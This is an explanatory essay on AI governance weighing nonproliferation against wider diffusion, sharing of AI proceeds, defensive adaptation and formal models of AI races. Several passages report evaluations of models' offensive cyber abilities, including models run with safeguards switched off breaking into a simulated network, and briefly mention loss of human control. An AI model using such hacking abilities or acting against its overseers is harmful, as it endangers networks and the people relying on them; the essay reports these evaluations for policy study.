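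Nonproliferation would leave great power with a few governments or companies, which is itself a route to catastrophe. States without the technology would also need a reason to comply. Under the nuclear system, countries that renounced weapons received help with peaceful nuclear technology, but Trager notes that critics blame this policy for weapons programmes that would not otherwise have existed. If the critics are right, money or security guarantees might be safer incentives. Nonproliferation is therefore compatible with sharing and may even depend on it.

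Open-weight models are only months behind, so restrictions on models may also provide only a short delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where people can manage the risks, and public investment in detecting and responding to misuse. Governments could use even a short delay to prepare in this way.

Some technical knowledge makes the world safer when it spreads. Trager gives the example of electronic locks that the United States developed to prevent people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and shared with the Soviet Union. An AI company could similarly publish a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models without publishing the models.

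### A shorter lead for careful developers

Faster diffusion could also leave a careful developer less time for safety work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expects that a monopoly on AI's benefits would be less likely if developers promptly published their code and research. But he also expects tighter competition, which would make it more likely that a developer could win only by skipping any safety method that takes time or limits performance.

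In a presentation the same year, Bostrom (2017) suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little, and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. With complete openness, the gap would be zero. If proper testing took six months, a developer with a two-year lead could do it and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead could not.

More recent work by Bostrom suggests that a short lead might be enough for much of the most useful safety research. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he expects this research to progress fastest just after an advanced system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and then to slow down. A pause of weeks to months could be long enough for most of that early progress. On this account, losing the last three months of a lead would matter more than shortening a lead from two years to one.

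Today's leading companies are too close to each other for any one of them to slow down much without being overtaken, but together they are some months ahead of the best open-weight models. Sharing that helped other developers catch up would therefore do the most damage to a joint pause, if the leaders ever agreed to one.

Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing resources could instead slow progress at the frontier, because advanced chips and other key inputs are in limited supply and sharing them might leave fewer for the leading developers. The leaders' advantage would shrink, but everyone might have more time before the most dangerous systems arrived.

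### What money could still do

Most of these arguments apply far less to sharing proceeds. A cash payment gives nobody a dangerous model or the knowledge to build one, and it does not directly help a laggard catch up. But recipients can spend it on chips and models. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues expected that a single training run might need up to $1 billion of compute by 2027. A $10 billion payment to one government could cover the compute for ten such runs, while the same amount divided among 100 million people would be $100 each.

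Even a government with the money may be unable to buy AI chips, because they are scarce and the United States tightly controls their export. Money is also unlikely to be the main obstacle for the richest states, which can already afford a large AI project, or for terrorists who can download a model for free. The concern is most serious for a state that has engineers and access to chips but lacks the money.

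The other argument is that people and treasuries that depend on AI income would have a financial interest in fast growth. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund shows how strong this link could be, because the board may add shares to the fund as the company's value rises. If those additions were measured from the November listing price, a 50% rise in the company's value could increase the fund from $75 billion to $157.5 billion. A safety rule that delayed the company's next model could therefore cost the fund's beneficiaries a lot of money.

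Bostrom hopes that self-interest would stop politicians who own shares in an AGI company from confiscating it, but the same self-interest might lead them to resist costly safety rules. Under an AI Growth Bond, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers and pay out the dividends. This would also help finance faster development.

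Even small payments might affect behaviour. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income could tempt half the world's population into an action that would devastate civilisation if that many people took it. A dividend could plausibly also lead people to support weaker safety rules, although that is a different kind of choice because one person's vote rarely changes the result.

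One counterargument is that recipients would also suffer in a catastrophe, and most would have much more to lose than their dividends. AI companies already have shareholders with a strong interest in growth. Transferring some of their shares to the public would spread that interest among more voters without necessarily making it stronger overall. A household that got 2% of its income from AI might well accept a slower pace, but a government that relied on AI for half its budget would find a pause very painful.

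A share of AI profits large enough to persuade a rival government to stop racing could also make it want the winner to go faster. Fixed payments would weaken that incentive because they would not rise with AI profits, but someone would still have to fund them if a safety pause caused those profits to fall.

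## The view that spreading the technology itself makes societies safer

Nonproliferation protects people only while a dangerous capability stays scarce. A third group of writers expects AI capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and wants societies to focus on withstanding misuse. Many also welcome the spread because it prevents anyone from having sole control of the technology, and because defenders need capable AI as much as attackers do.

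### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that spreading AI makes societies safer. They expect AI to change society much as electricity did, over decades and with people in control of it.

They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a criminal trying to steal passwords, because only the user knows what the email is for. Training the model to refuse such requests will therefore either block honest users or miss many criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials act at the point of attack, and they work whichever model the attacker used.

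Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing so that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights, does less damage. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help under almost any view of AI. They also want governments to promote competition, including through open-weight releases, and to make AI widely available for defence. They admit that these last two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They consider that danger speculative, so they would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course.

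A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), cites automated tools for finding software flaws as a precedent. For years, tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although attackers could download them as easily as anyone else, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because the owners of a system have better access to it than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

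### Defensive technology in many hands

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, cares more about which technologies spread. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for faster development of technologies that favour defence and don't require people to trust a central authority. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and cryptography that protects personal data.

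Buterin explains the idea by describing what would happen if each part were missing. If powerful technology spread without better defences, the world would face a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone might offer protection and then stay in charge for good. A central authority that ran the defences could itself be the source of danger. He says government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and he cites the total surveillance Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as an extreme case of central control. If everyone slowed down instead, the world would lose many of technology's benefits, and anyone who cheated would get ahead.

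Buterin endorses open AI less strongly than it may seem, because a model that helped attackers more than defenders would fail his test no matter how many people held it.

He also takes seriously the objection that dangerous AI might arrive before the defences do. His first answer is legal liability, possibly extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability seemed too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signed approvals from three international bodies to keep running, much as data centres would need regular signed approvals in Bostrom's shareholding proposal. This would involve a lot of central control, which he is wary of, but he would use it only in an emergency.

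### The adaptation buffer

Defenders need time to prepare for the spread of AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling this spread becomes less feasible as more developers build AI. They urge governments to also reduce the harm that a given level of spread would cause.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

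The buffer is temporary because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model rises. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough. Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks indefinite nonproliferation for AI would become similarly invasive and still fail.

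She does support limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time. Better forecasts would lengthen it too, because defenders could start earlier.

Recent buffers for hacking skills have been short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

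A buffer can also end gradually. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In July, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, an American government centre, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its developer then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, so attackers using Kimi K3 had gained only an unreliable version of the ability.

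### Sharing with defenders first

A developer can use the buffer by giving a new model to defenders before anyone else. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched on 7 April, is the main example so far. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

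Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

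The period of exclusive access was brief. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. The US government later used its export control rules to order a halt to all use of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October, security professionals could apply for Mythos 5.1 through an expanded programme with three levels of access.

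Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published on 11 June, offers evidence on how much defenders gained from Mythos Preview. It separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. On an index built from about 15 hacking tests, most of them about exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

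The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software.

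If money explains much of the increase, defenders could do a lot with models already on sale, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The result on exploits, however, supports some restriction. Epoch AI concluded that if everyone had those abilities, software makers would need to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

### Whether defence can keep pace

Finding software flaws has become easier than fixing them. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that by 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The number patched was low partly because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using another Anthropic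 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Meanwhile, AI models' hacking skills are improving quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months. By December 2026, two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

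Slow adoption may be the biggest problem for this view, and much of the evidence that adoption is slow comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. Their 2025 essay argues that organisations take years or decades to absorb a new technology because they have to change how they work. Hospitals and power companies will presumably be slow to adopt AI defences for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the follow-up that an attacker doesn't have to go through that process. They describe Project Glasswing as important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, small businesses and local agencies.

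That help would cost money and require many public bodies to work together. The two authors suspect this is why governments have neglected resilience, since a single order from the executive can be enough to restrict a few AI companies. Open access without the investment would leave out half of what they recommend.

This view had an early test in the autumn of 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview within six months of April. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked that spring. A wave of critical flaw disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert writes that he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. Companies that run large digital products had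 so far suffered the worst disruption, and public infrastructure was still working. The number of disclosures alone can't show whether he was right, since defenders disclose flaws to fix them.

Defence is also easier in software than in biology. A company can send a patch to millions of machines within hours. A new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and some people may refuse it, so an infection can spread in the meantime.

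A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, so governments can also defend by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous supplies. Kapoor and Narayanan rely heavily on these barriers in their argument. AI may be lowering the skill barrier, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If so, screening would have to stop a larger share of attempts.

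Some protection can work before anyone has identified the disease. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid-19. Filtered air slows its spread from the start, and pocket testers warn people when the virus is nearby. The virus dies out in two months, although only 60% of people follow the basic advice. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Countries would need to have most of this in place before an outbreak.

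In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens. That buffer may already be over, because open models have since trailed the frontier by less than a year. Air filtration and vaccine factories could take much longer than that to build.

### If restriction fails anyway

Supporters of diffusion reply that slow defences don't make restriction work any better. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to plan for a world where anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation is brittle, because if it is the main defence, one leak of model weights or one cheaper training method could defeat it. Nonproliferation would also leave many applications dependent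 on a few models, so a single flaw could expose all of them, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

Restricting access may still be worthwhile for a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it might help in the short run, and Project Glasswing depended on it, because defenders had a head start only while Anthropic withheld the model from others. In practice, these writers disagree with moderate supporters of nonproliferation mostly about how long to restrict access and how much to spend in the meantime.

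The case for waiting is stronger if the danger comes from the AI itself. Toner says her argument covers misuse but not a loss of human control, where people have far less experience of adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor think secure infrastructure would also help against AI systems that act against their users' intentions, but they assume people will remain in charge.

The other half of the reply is that restricting access concentrates power. Even the middle course did so to some degree, since Anthropic chose which organisations could protect themselves first and most of its original partners were large American companies. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced defensive tools, and it would be much harder to keep attackers out with that many users.

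## Does a smaller prize for winning make rivals more careful?

Supporters of sharing expect rivals to take fewer risks to win if they have less to lose from defeat. Several researchers have checked the logic of this claim with formal models of races. Most of the models support it, provided that sharing makes defeat less bad compared with a disaster. The size of the benefit varies between models, and in some it disappears if sharing also brings more rivals into the race.

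### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

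A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Sharing the winner's gains should lower e, because the loser then benefits from the winner's success.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team wins, but its closest rival limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, which happens at s = Δ/e. A leader whose lead is at least e can take every precaution (s = 1).

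With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster to 60%.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues consider every combination of capabilities that chance could produce. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). If μ is smaller than e, no lead is ever large enough for full safety, and the average risk is:

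Risk = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

If μ is at least as large as e, some leads are larger than full safety requires, and the formula needs a correction:

Risk = 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n)

In this version of the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams always increases it, because the best two are then likely to be closer in skill. A higher μ makes the race safer, since skill then matters more than cutting corners.

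### Pledging part of the prize

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to this race. The winner gives a share τ of its prize to causes that the teams have agreed on. A second kind of enmity, e_wc, measures how much the teams dislike those causes. At e_wc = 0 a team values the donation as highly as keeping the money, and at e_wc = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it. The teams then behave as they would in the original race with a lower level of enmity:

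New enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc)

If the teams value the causes fully, a pledge of half the prize halves enmity. If they consider the donations worthless, the fraction equals 1 and a pledge of any size has no effect. Similarly, a heavy tax would do nothing to slow this race if the companies thought the government would waste the money, because the tax would make winning and avoiding a disaster less attractive by the same proportion.

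Bova and colleagues also ask when companies would gain by signing the pledge. They assume it takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to give up money while its rivals keep theirs. If companies sign before they know who is ahead, they benefit from pledging the whole prize as long as e_wc is no higher than 1 minus the payoff they would expect without the pledge. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies (μ = 2, e = 0.5), the limit on e_wc is about 0.4.

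The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because the companies expect to gain little without an agreement. When there are many competitors, a company might gain by signing even if it disliked the causes more than a rival's victory.

Once the companies know their positions, the leader is the one that needs persuading to sign. It can gain by signing if e_wc is no higher than 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety it would choose without the pledge. Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.25 and e_wc is 0.2. Without a pledge, the leader would have a 25% chance of success. If it pledged 79% of the prize, it could take every precaution and would value the result at 0.84, up from 0.25. But a leader already far enough ahead to be fully safe would usually lose by signing.

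Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that made a pledge early in the race would rarely want to abandon it later, although the leader might want to weaken it. Whether the winner would pay is a separate problem.

### A worked example

Combining the two sets of formulas lets us compare the effect of a pledge with that of new rivals arriving. This example uses invented values, with enmity at 1, maximum capability μ at 0.5, and e_wc at 0.2. The calculation does not appear in either paper.

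| Number of teams | Share of prize pledged (τ) | New enmity | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 66% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 84% |

Pledging half of the prize reduces the risk by 13 percentage points, but raising the pledge from 50% to 80% reduces it by another 30. A company that gave away a tenth of its profits would hardly change the race.

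New rivals gradually undo the benefit. If sharing under an 80% pledge also allowed a third team to compete, the risk would be 51%. With eleven teams, it would be just below the original 83%, and with twelve it would be above. The pledge would still reduce risk, since twelve teams without one would face a risk of 96%. The example assumes that newcomers are as likely as the other teams to be highly capable. A country that received some chips but stayed far behind would have little effect on the leader.

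The results are sensitive to the other assumptions too:

- **What teams know:** If each team knows only its own capability, the 80% pledge reduces the risk from 83% to just 73%. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the risk falls from 75% to zero.
- **Where the money goes:** If the teams strongly dislike the causes (e_wc = 0.9), the 80% pledge reduces the risk from 83% to 77%.
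- **How dangerous the race is:** In the moderately dangerous race that Bova and colleagues use, the risk is 23% without a pledge. Pledging 80% to causes with an e_wc of 0.2 reduces it to 6%.

Real teams probably know a good deal about their own capability and something about their rivals', which puts them between the cases that produced the 73% and 40% results. These results are a fairly dependable guide to the direction of the effect, but not to its size.

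### When a laggard catches up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose rival gets closer has to cut safety or lose, unless its lead is still larger than the model's value for enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that the opposite can also happen. It models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. If it waits long enough, it will learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

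If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the risk of disaster, because it gives the laggard a version worth deploying. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys it immediately despite the danger. In that case, catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

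Giving chips or know-how to a rival could therefore make the race safer if that rival is desperate and already quite capable, but more dangerous if it is calmer. Sharing both money and technology could backfire, because the money might reduce enmity enough that the laggard is content to wait, and the technology might then give it a reason to deploy.

Stafford and colleagues find that enmity is the only factor with a consistent effect. Lowering it either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. They focus on the safest outcome that neither state has a reason to abandon, so two distrustful governments could end up with a more dangerous one.

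Safety research, by contrast, can increase the risk of disaster in their model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If research reduces that chance to just under 17%, both states start using it and the overall risk rises. Larger improvements eventually make everyone safer. Sharing a partial safety fix with a rival could therefore do harm, and this is more likely when enmity is low.

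### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead assume that a higher score only improves a state's chances of winning. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines by how much. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins about 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10.

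More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. When decisiveness is very low, neither state gains much by taking risks, and both choose full safety even if they are bitter enemies. When it is high, a race can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is low, and sharing a modest part of the proceeds would do little to reduce the danger.

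Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent far more on building one and went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of the physicists, still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

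Decisiveness also affects whether rivals should know how far ahead the others are. When decisiveness is high and the rivals are very hostile, sharing this information can be more dangerous than secrecy, because two states that find they are close will both cut back on safety. When decisiveness is lower, openness is safer because states that are far behind can see that racing is pointless. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

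The commercial AI race does not currently look very decisive, because the leading companies are close together and customers can switch when a better model appears. A race for a permanent military advantage could be much more decisive. If so, sharing proceeds would work best where the danger is already lower.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for example because both states test the technology. Each state then invests less in safety, because its rival gets part of the benefit, and the risk rises. Sharing model weights or chips could create this situation by letting losers deploy dangerous systems of their own.

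### Charity as a prize

These models treat each company as a single decision-maker, but its chief executive may have different interests from its shareholders. An online essay, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that a pledge to donate profits could make winning more attractive to the chief executive. A chief executive normally has little freedom to spend profits, which belong to the shareholders. If the company had to give half its profits to charity, its management would probably choose the charities.

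Without the pledge, a founder who owns 10% of the company is entitled to 10% of the profits. With a 50% pledge, the founder's own share falls to 5%, but the founder may also direct the half that goes to charity. For someone with strong political or social aims, controlling 55% of the profits could be worth much more than owning 10%.

The essay adds that a rival chief executive would have more to fear from losing. Many technology leaders disagree about politics, and they would hate to see a competitor spend trillions of dollars on causes they oppose. Many also own part of the companies they compete against, through pension funds and other investments, and a large donation would reduce the value of those shares.

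Bova and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that e_wc depends on who decides where the money goes, but they give the winner and the losers the same e_wc. Suppose instead that the winner chooses causes it values as highly as its own profits, and that the losers dislike those causes as much as they dislike the winner keeping the money. The pledge then leaves the difference between winning and losing unchanged, and the race is no safer. If the executive also gains control of money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, the race gets worse.

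Readers of the essay suggested several remedies:

- **An outside trust:** One reader pointed out that the proposals in the original Windfall Clause report would give the money to a trust outside the developer's control. The essay's author replied that no company was known to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design.
- **Board oversight:** The author expected boards to stop gross abuses but otherwise to leave managers free to choose. Many technology companies have weak boards, partly because founders hold shares with extra votes.
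- **Control by shareholders:** Shareholders could each direct a part of the donations in proportion to their holdings. The author agreed that this would improve the chief executive's incentives, but thought it would make the pledge less distinctive. Shareholders who already gave to charity could simply give less elsewhere.

The essay's preferred remedy is to name the beneficiaries in advance. If every company promised equal cash payments to everyone in the world, for example, no executive would gain influence by winning or need to worry about which causes a rival would fund. This seems the best answer, and it also suits the Bova model, which requires causes that all the competitors value. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting management choose the beneficiaries, but a weak one against pledges in general. It also applies to personal promises like that of Anthropic's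 founders, which may do little to reassure competitors if the founders choose the recipients.

### What the newest models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the effect of prize size. In it, three AI companies decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Faster research improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any company would wipe out all three.

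In Gan's main case, the winner gets half of the total value at stake, and all three companies split the other half equally, whoever wins. They spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the winner's prize is only a quarter of the total, which is equivalent to pooling half of the prize and dividing it equally among the companies, they spend about 8% and the chance falls to 49%. If arriving early did not help a company win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. A rule that set the best common pace for all three would reduce it to 6%.

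Giving the same money to outsiders would help less if the companies placed no value on what outsiders received. The winner's prize would then fall from a half to a third of what the companies have at stake, instead of to a quarter. Sharing with the public may therefore affect a race quite differently from sharing with rivals.

More competitors again raise the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. Complete openness lowers it in Gan's model. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the best common pace. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also benefit from the published findings.

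These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose to spend 50% on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, competition for the prize accounts for less of the danger. Much of the rest arises because each company ignores most of the risk it imposes on the others, which a smaller prize does not change.

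Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can either race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. They allow the harm from a catastrophe to be much greater than the benefit of a safe victory, which makes restraint easier to justify. They find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, both states will keep to a pause under a wider range of conditions.

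Their formulas give a rough size for this effect. Take two equally capable states that are fairly certain the technology is possible. If the winner takes everything, a state will match its rival's pause only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, that threshold falls to 0.8. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is much higher, at 8.9 in the first case and 5.9 in the second. Between the two thresholds in each case, which is a wide range, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. A smaller prize doesn't determine which one the states end up in, so to pause together they also need some reason to trust each other.

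*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If the danger of moving ahead of safety research is high enough, each can profitably hold back without an agreement or any sharing of gains. At intermediate levels of danger they may hold back or race, and at low levels they race. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

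Fudenberg and Koh do not study profit sharing, but their model suggests that it would slow companies down only in some cases. Pooling profits would reduce the reward for getting ahead, which should help two companies hold back if both prefer that. It would not help if the danger is low enough that both earn more by advancing quickly together, because they would then be racing for growth rather than to beat each other.

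Repeated play looks less promising in an earlier model. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) find that teams do not become safer if some of them start carefully and then copy whatever their rival did last. One reason for the difference is probably that a disaster in this model hurts only the team that took the risk. Another is the large prize at the end, which can outweigh everything the teams earn along the way. As long as the prize stays that large, reducing it does not affect which strategy spreads. If cutting corners makes a team 50% faster, teams tend to ignore safety, against their common interest, whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

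Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds that a smaller gap between winning and losing generally makes rivals more careful, but with more conditions. The gap may need to shrink a lot, and rules that bind every competitor could achieve more.

### War, domination and status

None of these models allows a state losing the race to attack the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a rival may start a war to prevent a shift in power, but leave that danger out to study accidents. A promised share of the gains might not prevent such an attack if the losing state expected to be defenceless after the race and so unable to insist on its share.

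The models can represent the fear of domination as high enmity, but most do not separate it from the loss of money. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity might be high either because states are already rivals or because the technology gives the winner a very large advantage. Money might offset only part of this enmity. If only 30% of the enmity in the worked example comes from the loss of money, and the 80% pledge shrinks only that part, the risk with two teams would fall from 83% to 78%, instead of to 40%.

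Armstrong and colleagues also exclude cases in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Governments may come close to that preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

The models also leave out the status of coming first, which a share of the money cannot replace. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that technology races can bring prestige, but their model includes only military and economic benefits.

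Most of the models also have just two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states might take part in a real one. Smaller states are among the most likely recipients of shared technology, so two-player models leave out one of the main ways sharing could increase the danger.

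### Evidence that could settle the question

Experiments with people have started to test some of these ideas. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect in its title, which fits the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI models in a two-player game where each player chooses between safe progress and faster, riskier progress. The experimenters varied the level of risk but kept the winner's prize at 100 points. A simple next step would be to give the loser 0, 20 or 50 of those points and see whether players chose the safe option more often. The game would also need a disaster that ruins both players, since each player's risks currently threaten only their own winnings.

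Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Gan points out that the speed of a race reflects both the size of the prize and how much arriving early helps to win it, so researchers cannot separate the two effects just by watching companies race. They would need cases in which the prize changed and little else did.

Existing shareholdings offer a weak test. Google still competes with Anthropic despite owning 13.4% of it, but a stake of that size should have little effect. If two rivals each owned 13.4% of the other, the risk in the worked example would fall from 83% to about 80%, a change too small to detect in practice.

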